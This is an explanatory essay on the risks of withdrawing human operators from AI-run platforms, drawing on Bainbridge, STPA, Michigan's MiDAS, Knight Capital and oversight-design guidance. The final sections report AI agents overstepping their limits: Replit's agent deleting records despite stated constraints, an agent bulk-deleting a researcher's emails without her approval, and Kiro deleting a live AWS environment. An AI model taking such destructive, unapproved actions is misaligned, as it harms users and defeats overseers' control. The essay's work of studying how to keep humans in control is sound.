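# Monitoring risks when human operators are removed from complex AI-run platforms

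## What it means to take the operators away

An AI-run platform is a service used by many people or machines, in which automated or AI systems make and carry out the routine decisions. Examples include robotaxi fleets, cloud providers' networks, electronic exchanges, and benefit offices and social networks that use software to assess claims or filter posts. Operators are the people whose job is to watch, approve, correct or restart such a system while it runs. In the early 1980s, researchers were already arguing about what happens when operators do less of the work in process plants and cockpits. The question now comes up wherever an organisation hands a service over to AI.

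"Taking the operators away" covers several changes with different consequences, and an organisation can make some of them without noticing. To tell them apart, it helps to start with what role, if any, a person has in the machine's decisions.

### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the decision-making process in which the system takes in information, decides and acts. A person in the loop approves each action. A person on the loop watches and can step in. A person out of the loop learns of the action afterwards, if at all.

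Keeping a safe distance from the car in front illustrates all three positions. Mitsubishi's 1992 system, which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) uses as an illustration, only warned of an obstacle. The car did not slow down unless the driver braked, so the driver was in the loop. Many cars now downshift, ease the throttle or brake by themselves while the driver watches and can override them, which puts the driver on the loop. A robotaxi with an empty front seat keeps its distance alone, and the company's staff are out of the loop, finding a hard stop in the records the next day if they look. *Principles into Practice* splits this last position further, with a separate "after-the-loop" category for people who review the system's work once it has finished. The distinction matters little to the passenger, because nobody can intervene during the ride in either case.

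DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Department of Defense to stop using terms like "in the loop" and "on the loop". His main complaint, which is a good one, is that they depend on which tasks the loop includes. The same driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and distance. He adds that the terms don't specify how much involvement counts. So a company that promises "a human in the loop" tells its customers very little unless it names the action the human approves.

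The operators' role can also vary within one platform. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving shuttle in Bryan, Texas, which staff monitor from a call centre. When the shuttle stops for a pedestrian or an object, a staff member has to authorise the restart. The staff are in the loop for restarts and on the loop for the rest of the journey.

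A person can also be formally in the loop but mentally out of it. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch automation, which makes them slow or wrong when they must take over. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count even accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as a form of out-of-the-loop performance, so a clerk who approves every decision may already have lost some of that awareness and skill.

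### Four kinds of removal

The mildest kind of removal is to stop asking operators for approval. The system acts first, and the person who used to approve or refuse each action now sees it only afterwards. That person moves from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop", and the organisation loses the chance to refuse an action before it happens.

Dropping continuous monitoring goes further. People look at the system only after an alarm or a complaint, so the organisation no longer catches unusual behaviour that no alarm was set up to detect. Backup drivers in test cars did this kind of monitoring, and in October 2020 the robotaxi company Cruise received a California permit to run cars without them.

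An organisation can also move its operators off site or keep fewer of them. Their formal position in the loop may stay the same, but a remote operator relies on what the cameras and sensors transmit and may divide attention among many vehicles, a role that Mutzenich and colleagues compare to an air traffic controller's.

The last kind is the loss of the people who understand the system. They retire, change jobs or are made redundant, and the organisation may not think of this as automation. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noticed that the automated plants of her day relied on monitoring by former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. Research knowledge can be lost in the same way. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* warns that a third of the engineering workforce has retired or will do so within ten years, taking with it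 what aviation learned about automation between 1970 and 2000.

Some of these changes are easier to undo than others. An organisation can switch an approval step back on in an afternoon, but rebuilding understanding takes longer because, as Bainbridge argues, people acquire that kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Most later work on the subject starts from Bainbridge's five-page paper. It begins with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore tries to design the operator out. Bainbridge sees two ironies in this. The first is that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The second is that the designer automates only what he can work out how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks to which the designer may have given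 little thought.

Automation handles routine operation and leaves people the hard part, the abnormal cases. They have to monitor the process and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.

Taking over a process requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move it to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice overshoots and swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may perform like the novice. He will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own clumsy correction.

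Taking control also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people recall well only if they recall it often, and a picture of its current state. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their turn to build that picture. An operator who must act as soon as an alarm sounds doesn't have time to do this.

Monitoring an automated system is hard for people. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms are therefore needed to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions in real time, because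 engineers installed it to decide faster, and on more dimensions, than a person does. They can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable.

When a person has to take over, something is already wrong and the process needs unusual actions, so that person ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation has left them less practised. This leads to Bainbridge's last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

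Bainbridge based her argument on what psychologists knew about skill, memory and attention. Experimental evidence that automation erodes operators' skills is scarce, according to De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, because a proper test would have to hold two groups of operators to different habits for a long time. They describe a 1958 laboratory study in which people learned to keep a model plane level and on target. When the participants returned one to two years later, they did worse in the first fifteen minutes than they had at the end of practice. Other studies found that people retain such tracking skills rather well and forget step-by-step procedures more readily. If that is right, Bainbridge's worry probably applies more to a cloud service than to a car, because restoring a failed database is mostly a matter of following procedures.

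Bainbridge's argument also assumes that a person stays on as the backup. Without that person, nobody is given an impossible monitoring task, but the rare hard cases still occur, and they are left to an engineer at home, a remote assistant, a passenger, or whatever response the designer guessed at in advance. She did consider processes that cannot wait for a person. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she would have the system shut itself down. If a failure takes only seconds from start to finish, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process.

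AI does not seem to have made any of this easier. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) finds the original warnings still relevant and adds new ones, including that people struggle to understand AI systems and that the systems' limits are hard to see.

### Situation awareness and the three hazards

The newly summoned operator lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer whose work shaped the field, divides it into three levels: perception of the critical facts, comprehension of what they mean, and projection of what will happen next. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* restates these levels for crews who run ships from elsewhere. De Winter and colleagues illustrate them with a parked sports car. A passing driver sees that the car's front wheel is turned, understands that it might pull out, and foresees having to brake.

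An engineer on a platform can reach the first level without reaching the other two. For example, a dashboard may show her that payments are failing, but she may not understand that two data centres now hold different versions of the accounts. Without understanding that, she cannot foresee that a restart will let one version overwrite the other.

Studies more often find that automation lowers awareness than that it raises it. In one early experiment, people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored it. But De Winter and colleagues point to studies in which drivers of automated cars knew more about the road than they would have when driving manually, apparently because they had spare attention and a reason to use it.

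Removing the operators creates three hazards: nobody knows what the system is doing, help comes too late, and nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Each hazard tends to lead to the next.

Correcting a fault takes time, because someone must notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act. Operators who have lost awareness take longer to notice and understand it, and the automation can add to the delay. Bainbridge describes automatic controllers that keep compensating for a fault, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the general pattern an automation conundrum: the more reliable and robust the system, the less aware its operators are and the less likely they are to manage a takeover when it needs one. The time available may also be very short. In the 2018 crash of an Uber test car in Arizona, according to Mutzenich and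 colleagues, the software took 6 seconds to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and determined only 1.3 seconds before the collision that it had to brake hard. Anyone relying on the software to identify the danger would have had those 1.3 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act.

When an operator arrives only after the damage is done, it is hard to say who is responsible. People usually blame someone who could have foreseen a harm and prevented it, and the operator could do neither. The designer did not choose that particular action, and the manager saw only a weekly summary. There may be nobody who meets the conditions for blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The blame can also fall on the nearest person, even though they had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish describes a person in this position as a moral crumple zone.

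Unclear responsibility also weakens monitoring, because people have little reason to watch a function that nobody is clearly in charge of. Bainbridge makes the related point that operators who do not know which tasks the computer is handling run into the same problems as a human team that has never settled who is responsible for what.

### Why organisations do it anyway

Cost is the most obvious reason to take operators away. A taxi firm that replaces each driver with one remote operator still pays one person per car, which Mutzenich and colleagues note would make little economic sense. Savings begin when one person looks after several machines.

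Speed and volume are often more pressing. *How to run a company* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports on a conference panel at which Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, described trillions of transactions and AI agents that communicate directly with each other. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," he said. Executives who sell automated services have an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. If a program can repair a security flaw in seconds, a ten-minute wait for a signature accounts for most of the delay. Some work also goes well without people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a 2025 contest in which systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws under a strict no-human rule.

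The third reason is that people make mistakes. Investigators of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant found operator errors among its causes. In *Ironies of Automation*, a later tribute to Bainbridge's paper, Strauch recalls that managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for operators to be removed altogether. Adding a person to an automated process can make it worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer was extra work.

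Strauch answers that an automated system without operators still contains human error, since people designed it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, treating human variability as an indispensable asset on which most of the field's solutions depend. This view has some merit, because accident investigators record operators' errors, but usually nobody files a report when an operator corrects a problem before it causes an accident. A record of past errors will therefore overstate what an organisation gains by removing people.

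The case for removing operators is therefore strongest where somebody can check the output against a known answer. Diya Jolly of the accounting-software firm Xero said on the same conference panel that an agent can go pretty far when the outcome is deterministic, but that it becomes really hard to take the human out when the decision involves judgement.

### Drift without a decision

Some organisations end up without operators even though they never chose to. Ghanem describes a slide from humans in the loop to on the loop to out of it, and attributes it to automation complacency and machine speed. Complacency means that people check a system less because it has usually been right. He cites research that found this effect in experts as well as novices, and found that training does little to prevent it. Machine speed turns the approval step into a bottleneck that somebody eventually removes.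 Ghanem argues from these two forces and from the experience of other safety-critical fields, but does not count how many organisations have lost their operators this way.

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office approves every decision the software proposes. The software is nearly always right, so after a few months she reads only the first line of each case. Then claims double without a matching increase in staff. To clear the backlog, her manager lets small claims through without approval, and she watches them scroll past on a list. Later she is given other duties, and a weekly summary replaces the list. Each step is reasonable and looks reversible, but nobody ever decides that the software should settle claims alone.

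The loop vocabulary makes such a slide harder to see because its terms set no minimum for involvement. Someone who clicks "approve" every two seconds still counts as a human in the loop, so the office can leave its policy document unchanged. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) avoids this problem by classing some weapons as fully autonomous even though they technically have a human on the loop. The US military's shift has at least been public. In 2021 a colonel responsible for defences against small drones told reporters that the military had no authority to put a human out of the loop. By 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. An office drifts without any such announcement. If it later wants to restore its approval step, the caseworkers who could judge a claim unaided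 may already have left.

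## Listing the operators' tasks and the time each one allows

An organisation that plans to withdraw its operators needs a list of their tasks. For each one, the list must show who or what will take it over and how long it can safely go undone. Procedures and job descriptions are a starting point, but they leave out much of what operators do.

### Finding the work nobody wrote down

A list of operators' tasks can come out too short if the designer looks only at the automated process. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) describes this problem on highly automated warships, where the operator is "excluded from the process, but not from the larger task". An automated process appears to run by itself when seen on its own, but people still supply what it needs at its start and end, maintain it and correct its errors.

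A taxi driver's job includes more than driving. The driver also notices a wallet on the back seat, a door that hasn't shut properly or a passenger who has fallen ill. A company that automates the driving must still deal with all of this, though its job description for drivers may mention none of it.

The most direct way to find tasks missing from the written procedure is for an analyst to sit beside the operators for whole shifts, including a night and a busy day. The analyst writes down everything the operators touch, look up or say to each other, and what prompted it. Comparing these notes with the procedure shows the missing tasks, such as a phone call that someone always makes to another team before a restart. But serious faults are rare, and the analyst will probably not be there when one happens.

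Logs show operators' work over a long period. Operators' early corrections rarely appear in formal incident reports, so the analyst should also check restarts, overrides, manual edits and the team's chat messages. For example, an operator who has edited the same field by hand every Monday for two years is doing a task the software doesn't do.

Interviews can explain the actions that logs record, though asking operators directly what they look for tends to produce little detail. Frizell and Weir note that people are typically unaware of the cues they use to judge a scene. It works better to pick one real event and go through it minute by minute, asking what first seemed wrong, what else it could have been, and what a newcomer would have missed. Psychologists call a structured version of this the critical decision method. Answers can also be skewed, because people who expect to lose their jobs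 have a reason to make the work sound indispensable, and people who break a rule to keep the system running have a reason to keep quiet about it.

Work that operators do but nobody has written down sometimes looks like a defect. In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on MiDAS, a system that searched for fraudulent benefit claims, decided whether the claimant was guilty and collected the money. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a contractor recommended the automation to "reverse the Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud". Staff thought the finding too punitive. Under state law a claimant committed fraud only by misleading the agency on purpose, so staff who hesitated may have been checking for intent by asking themselves whether the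 person had just misread a form. They may also have let some real fraud through. The agency could have found out by interviewing staff about a dozen actual cases.

### Working backwards from the losses

Observation, logs and interviews are useful for finding tasks that people already perform, but less useful for finding tasks that nobody has yet had to perform because the fault that calls for them hasn't happened. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) instead starts with unacceptable outcomes. It grew out of the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Frizell and Weir mention her when explaining how a complex system can fail while working exactly as its programmers intended.

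MiDAS is a good subject for this exercise because its if-then rules are easy to follow. The same court, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called the software "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the weeks in which people had drawn benefits. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS spread it evenly over the thirteen weeks. Someone who earned wages in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March therefore appeared to have been working in March.

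MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to answer online or fourteen by post. Under the rules, failing to answer counted as lying on purpose, and so did certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if the person denied having given false information intentionally. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

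An analyst using STPA begins by naming the losses and the hazards that can lead to them. One loss here is that an honest claimant pays a fraud penalty. The corresponding hazard is a fraud finding that stands without evidence of intent. Paying benefits to dishonest claimants is also a loss, and an analyst who left it out would conclude that the agency should never accuse anyone.

The next step is a diagram of the control structure, which shows everyone and everything that gives commands or responds to them. Managers are at the top because they set the rules. The examiners and MiDAS, which issue the findings, are below them, and claimants and employers are at the bottom. Commands run downwards as questionnaires, notices and demands for payment, and feedback runs upwards as answers, wage records and letters returned by the post office.

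For each command, the analyst then asks how it could cause harm. STPA distinguishes four ways, and Michigan's process was open to all of them:

- Nobody gives a command that the situation requires. A questionnaire comes back undelivered and nobody sends another.
- Somebody gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as a fraud notice to a person who never saw the questions.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The finding goes out before the employer has said which weeks the person worked.
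- The command stops too soon or continues too long. The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015, but in January 2017 a federal judge still had to order it to halt collection on the old ones until staff had reviewed them, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Finally, the analyst looks for the causes of each unsafe command, often in information that was missing or wrong when the command went out. The post office frequently returned the agency's letters, but the agency didn't update MiDAS, which kept sending letters to the same addresses. Federal inspectors found that nobody was checking for undeliverable e-mail either. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press story based on the agency's records, also reports that a fault in importing data often led the system to accuse people without all the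 information it needed.

The diagram is particularly useful to anyone planning to remove operators because it shows the operator as a box. When the designer deletes that box, each arrow connected to it needs a new destination. In a staffed office, for example, someone opens a returned envelope and may make a phone call about it. If the redrawn diagram doesn't show where that envelope goes, the designer has found a task that still needs to be reassigned.

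STPA takes a lot of work, and it produces a long list of unsafe commands with no estimate of how likely each one is. It is also easy to apply to a failure that has already happened. Still, an analyst in 2013 could have used the diagram alone to ask what happens when a claimant never sees the letter, without foreseeing the details of MiDAS's trouble.

### What human handling achieved in Michigan

Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings, and the results allow a rough comparison between the findings MiDAS made alone and those people had handled. The best-known figure, a 93% error rate, comes from an early, partial review of the computer-only findings. Another Associated Press (2017) report attributes it to Sander Levin, the congressman who had asked for the inquiry.

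The complete review gave a lower figure. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that the state reversed 85% of 40,195 findings the computer had made by itself, and 44% of another 22,589 cases the computer had opened and then referred to an investigator. The 93% comes from a different review, so the proper comparison is between 85% and 44%. Altogether the agency overturned 43,928 findings, according to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (MIRS News Service, 2017).

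A reversal meant that the fraud finding was wrong or unsupported, but the person might still have owed money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

The error rate was about half as high when a person was involved, but human involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups differed in other ways and it isn't certain which cases belonged in which group. Computer-only findings made up 64% of the total in the final review. Three months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the share at about 40%, or a little over 20,000 of roughly 50,000. The district court's opinion mentions an agency estimate of only 14.8%.

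The court's description of the process suggests how the counts could differ so much. A case passed through several stages, and a person could carry out any of them except generating the questionnaire. The file listed either an employee's name or the word "batch" beside each stage, so whether a case counted as automated depended on the stage examined. Hyon Pak, another of the people who sued, answered questionnaires on paper in 2012. Two years later an employee entered his answers into MiDAS and opened his cases, and "batch" closed them about four hours later. One employee testified that she saw no sign of an automated decision, and another swore that she had decided the cases herself.

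The claimants differed too. The federal inspectors found that most of the intentional-fraud cases they examined had gone through automatically because nobody had returned the questionnaire. The human-handled cases had included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). This difference matters because the reviewers overturned every finding that rested on a failure to respond.

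That rule could account for the whole gap. Suppose 73% of the computer-only findings rested on silence, so the reviewers reversed all of them, and they reversed the other 27% at the same 44% rate as the human-handled cases. The overall reversal rate would be 0.73 + (0.27 × 0.44), or 85%. This is only an illustration, because the true share is unknown and some human-handled findings also rested on silence. But it shows that the figures are compatible with investigators having been no more accurate than the software on similar cases. The review also left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals, which may not have been spread evenly between the groups.

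Whatever the right comparison, the 44% shows that putting a person somewhere in the process was not enough to make it safe. It amounts to about 9,900 fraud findings that the agency could not defend even though a person had been involved. Nobody had investigators handle a group of cases without the computer, so the figures can't show how many errors the people introduced.

The agency's interim results help explain why. By May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 findings in which staff had some involvement, and in 72% of those reversals the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. An employee who used the same averaged wages as the computer would have reached the same wrong answer. The court adds that staff could use the same logic trees to decide cases. In a further 15% of the reversals, the reviewers managed to contact the claimant and learned something new.

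In Michelle Davison's case file, all but one entry had an employee's name beside it. The agency sent her questionnaire to an address where, she said, she probably no longer lived. She later phoned to unlock her online account and gave the address of a homeless shelter, but nobody resent the questionnaire, and the agency found her guilty of fraud. She eventually won her appeal. None of the people who handled her file was responsible for making sure she had seen the questions.

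The district court found strong evidence that MiDAS's procedures fell short of basic due process, but the supervisors were not held to account in that lawsuit. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), an appeals court ruled for two of them because the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. Since August 2015, trained staff at the agency have investigated every suspected fraud and contacted the claimant or employer when they needed more information, restoring both human review and phone contact.

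### A table of tasks and a test for each

The table below shows how such a list might look for an imaginary benefits office about to automate its decisions. Claimants have fourteen days to answer a questionnaire and thirty more to appeal, as under Michigan's rules for people who chose to be contacted by post. The other times are invented, and response times are for a slow case.

| Task | Signal used | New owner | Response time | Time to harm |
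|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a claimant whose letter came back | Returned envelope | Nobody | Never | 44 days, when the right to appeal runs out |
| Ask an employer which weeks someone worked | Identical wages in all thirteen weeks | Caseworker with a queue | 25 days | 44 days |
| Recognise that a claimant misunderstood a question | Confused phone call | Call-centre worker, who can only pass it on | 60 days | 44 days |
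| Notice that the employers' wage file is incomplete | File smaller than last week's | Automatic check that suspends decisions | 2 minutes | 6 hours, when the night's decisions go out |
| Hold a payment run that has gone wrong | Total far above normal | Engineer on call at home | 70 minutes | 45 minutes, when the bank sends the money |

The "signal" column deserves as much care as the others, because automation can remove the signal along with the operator. For example, once the office moves to e-mail, it no longer gets returned envelopes. The new owner, whether a person or a machine, also needs the power to correct the problem. The call-centre worker in the third row hears about the misunderstanding at once but cannot correct it, so the misunderstanding takes sixty days to reach someone who can.

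The last two columns provide the test. A task is safe to hand over only if

noticing + alerting + understanding + deciding + acting < time to harm.

The time allowed is counted from when the fault starts, which may be long before anyone hears an alarm. In the payment run, a faulty rule begins to double every payment at 2:00 a.m. A check of the totals detects this after 12 minutes, and it takes another 8 to wake the engineer. She spends 25 minutes confirming that the payments have doubled and that the office hasn't just received more claims. She isn't allowed to stop payments herself, so it takes her 15 minutes to reach a manager who is, and then 10 to halt the run. The run therefore stops 70 minutes after the fault began, 25 minutes after the bank sent the money.

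Breaking down the total response time shows where it can be shortened. Letting the engineer stop the run without permission brings it to 55 minutes, which is still too long. Checking the payment totals every minute would cut another 11 minutes, leaving one minute to spare. People trying to speed up a response often forget that they can also extend the time to harm. Here, it might be easier to ask the bank to hold the payments until 4:00 a.m., which would extend that time to two hours.

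The planner should not use the average response time, because it can fall within the limit even when some responses don't. If 90 out of 100 responses take 20 minutes and the other 10 take 70, the average is 25 minutes, which is below the 45 allowed, but the office would still send out the wrong money ten times. A response that is slow at one stage also tends to be slow at the others, since a fault that is hard to notice is often hard to understand, and at night the manager is asleep too. The planner should therefore add up the times for all the stages on one bad night, rather than the typical time for each stage. Time to harm also varies, so the planner should use its shortest plausible value.

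Rehearsals help find slow responses, but ruling them out takes many rehearsals. If one response in twenty is late, there is still about a one-in-five chance that thirty rehearsals in a row will all finish on time. It takes about sixty on-time rehearsals in a row to make a late rate that high implausible. Few organisations will run that many, so it makes sense to rehearse under the worst conditions they can arrange.

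A backup system can make the human response slower. Frizell and Weir imagine an automatic recovery system that tries to fix a fault before anyone calls a person. If it fails, the person arrives later, finds more damage and must first work out where help is needed. The time the recovery system spends trying therefore counts toward the total response time. PIARC, the World Road Association, notes in its guide for road operators that someone may know what to do and still be unable to do it because the alert came too late.

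Frizell and Weir would avoid the problem by leaving the operator in control or automating a task so completely that nobody expects a person to step in, even when the automation fails. That makes sense for a warship that has just taken battle damage, but it seems too strict for a benefits office, where a caseworker has 44 days to read a file and make a few calls. At the other extreme, an AI agent deleted the software company PocketOS's data in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to prevent it.

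Michigan failed the test by a wide margin. A claimant could lose the right to appeal within about six weeks, while the agency took 22 months to switch off the automatic findings and another two years to finish reviewing them. The wait for a settlement was nearly nine years (University of Michigan, 2024).

### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its trading software. It still had human operators, and senior staff noticed the problem almost immediately. These details come from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

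Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the accident, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter originally stopped Power Peg from sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. Knight had moved that counter elsewhere in 2005 and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

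When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and did not stop. In STPA's terms, a command continued too long because feedback was missing. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

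A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping the router five minutes after the open would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

This assumes that the loss grew at a constant rate, which it probably did not. The SEC gives only a total, and Knight ultimately realised the loss on the positions it had built up, not minute by minute. While trying to fix the fault, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then started to run Power Peg as well. If most of the unwanted trading came after that, an early stop would have saved more than $409 million. But the 212 orders had arrived before the market opened, so the first few minutes may have been unusually busy, in which case an early stop would have saved less.

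The time to harm depends on how large a loss Knight could accept. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices, and it stayed in business. Losing $10.2 million a minute, it would have passed that figure 44 seconds after the open.

Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly but were slow at nearly every task that followed. They could see positions building up in one account, but it collected trades from several sources, and they could not tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedures for responding to a serious incident, so its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. The team then removed the wrong code.

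Nobody could have diagnosed the fault in 44 seconds, but an employee allowed to disconnect the router as soon as the positions looked wrong might have done so within five minutes, without knowing the cause. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An automatic stop would have been faster still. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew steadily to their final $6.65 billion, they passed that limit in less than a second.

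Knight also had a much earlier chance to respond. From about 8:01 that morning, one of its internal systems sent staff e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 there were 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, which was a weakness in the design of its monitoring. Someone who watched positions had 44 seconds, while someone who read the first e-mail had 89 minutes before the market opened. A table of Knight's tasks would have shown that reading these e-mails offered a good signal and plenty of time, but that nobody was assigned to do it.

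In 2011 Knight's compliance department inventoried the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but it did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description that followed left out one trading desk until July 2012, although that desk had produced erroneous trades in the preceding months. After the test-data loss, Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could also send unwanted orders.

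## Choosing which actions still need a person's approval

Knight's router sent millions of orders without anyone's approval, and most of Michigan's fraud findings also went out unapproved. Requiring a person to approve every action also fails, because people who face hundreds of requests a day stop reading them. The organisation has to pick the few actions that deserve a person's full attention and control the rest by other means.

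### Sorting actions into four classes

The planner first lists everything the system can do, including permitted actions it has never taken. Each entry names the action and its target, because the same command could delete a test database or the customers' database. For each entry, the planner supposes the system takes the action wrongly, then estimates three things.

Reversibility is the time and work it takes to put everything back. The planner should count on a backup only after someone has restored one and timed it. Reach is how many people, records, machines or dollars one mistake can affect, and how badly it can hurt the worst-affected person. The planner should judge reach by what the system's permissions allow, not by what the system usually does. Speed is how soon a mistake causes harm, which the planner again compares with the staff's response time.

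The planner then takes the first rule below that fits:

1. If a single wrong action could do serious harm that staff could not undo in time, require prior approval. Nothing happens until a named person agrees.
2. If the action is hard to undo but the harm would be tolerable and the action can wait, delay it. The system announces what it will do and goes ahead after a set time unless someone vetoes it.
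3. If one wrong action would do little harm but many would do a lot, set automatic limits. The system acts alone up to a fixed number, amount or rate, and the platform blocks anything beyond that.
4. Otherwise, let the system act freely and keep a record.

An action that needs approval waits until someone responds, whereas a delayed action goes ahead unless someone vetoes it in time. A veto is therefore the wrong control for any harm the organisation could not accept even once. The delay must also be long enough for someone who responds slowly, including over a weekend.

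The imaginary benefits office might sort four of its actions like this:

| Action | Undoing a mistake | Reach | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a claimant to return a form | Send a second letter | One person, slight harm | Free action |
| Pay an approved claim | Weeks of recovering money | One person, but thousands a night | Automatic limit on each payment and on the night's total |
| Delete closed case files | Impossible | Thousands of files, rarely needed | Fourteen-day delay with a veto |
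| Issue a fraud finding | Months of appeals | One person, severe harm | Prior approval |

Some actions could do serious harm but cannot wait for a person's approval, such as closing a security hole that attackers are already using. A person can approve a rule for such an action in advance, with strict limits on how much it may change at once. If no limit would make a mistake tolerable, the organisation should follow Bainbridge's advice about unstoppable processes and not automate the action.

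Changing an action to make it safer is often easier than requiring a person to approve it. If "delete" hides a file for thirty days before erasing it, most mistaken deletions are easy to reverse, so nobody has to approve deletions.

The limits also have to be set outside the AI system, in permissions it cannot change. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes an investor who wrote his constraints in capital letters for Replit's coding agent. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. A researcher at Meta told another agent to suggest which e-mails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. That agent began deleting her messages in bulk after its memory system dropped the instruction.

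### Kiro, December 2025

In mid-December 2025 a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" on which the service ran. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called this outage and another "small but entirely foreseeable".

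Amazon blamed user error, saying that a role (a set of access permissions) was misconfigured and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. It called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* adds Amazon's statements that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

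These accounts mostly agree on the main event. Significant changes normally need approval from several people, according to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which relays the Financial Times. Kiro inherited the engineer's permissions, which were too broad, so the deletion never triggered that requirement. A person with those permissions could have done the same damage, as Amazon says, but would probably have hesitated before deleting a live environment. Amazon had been relying on that hesitation without knowing it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for the tool. That goal gave engineers a reason to hand work over to it.

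If Kiro asked for authorisation, it asked someone who had already given it the problem. Prior approval by a second person would have stopped the deletion if the platform had required it for every live environment, regardless of whose permissions the agent was using. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Giving the agent its own, narrower permissions would also have prevented the deletion.

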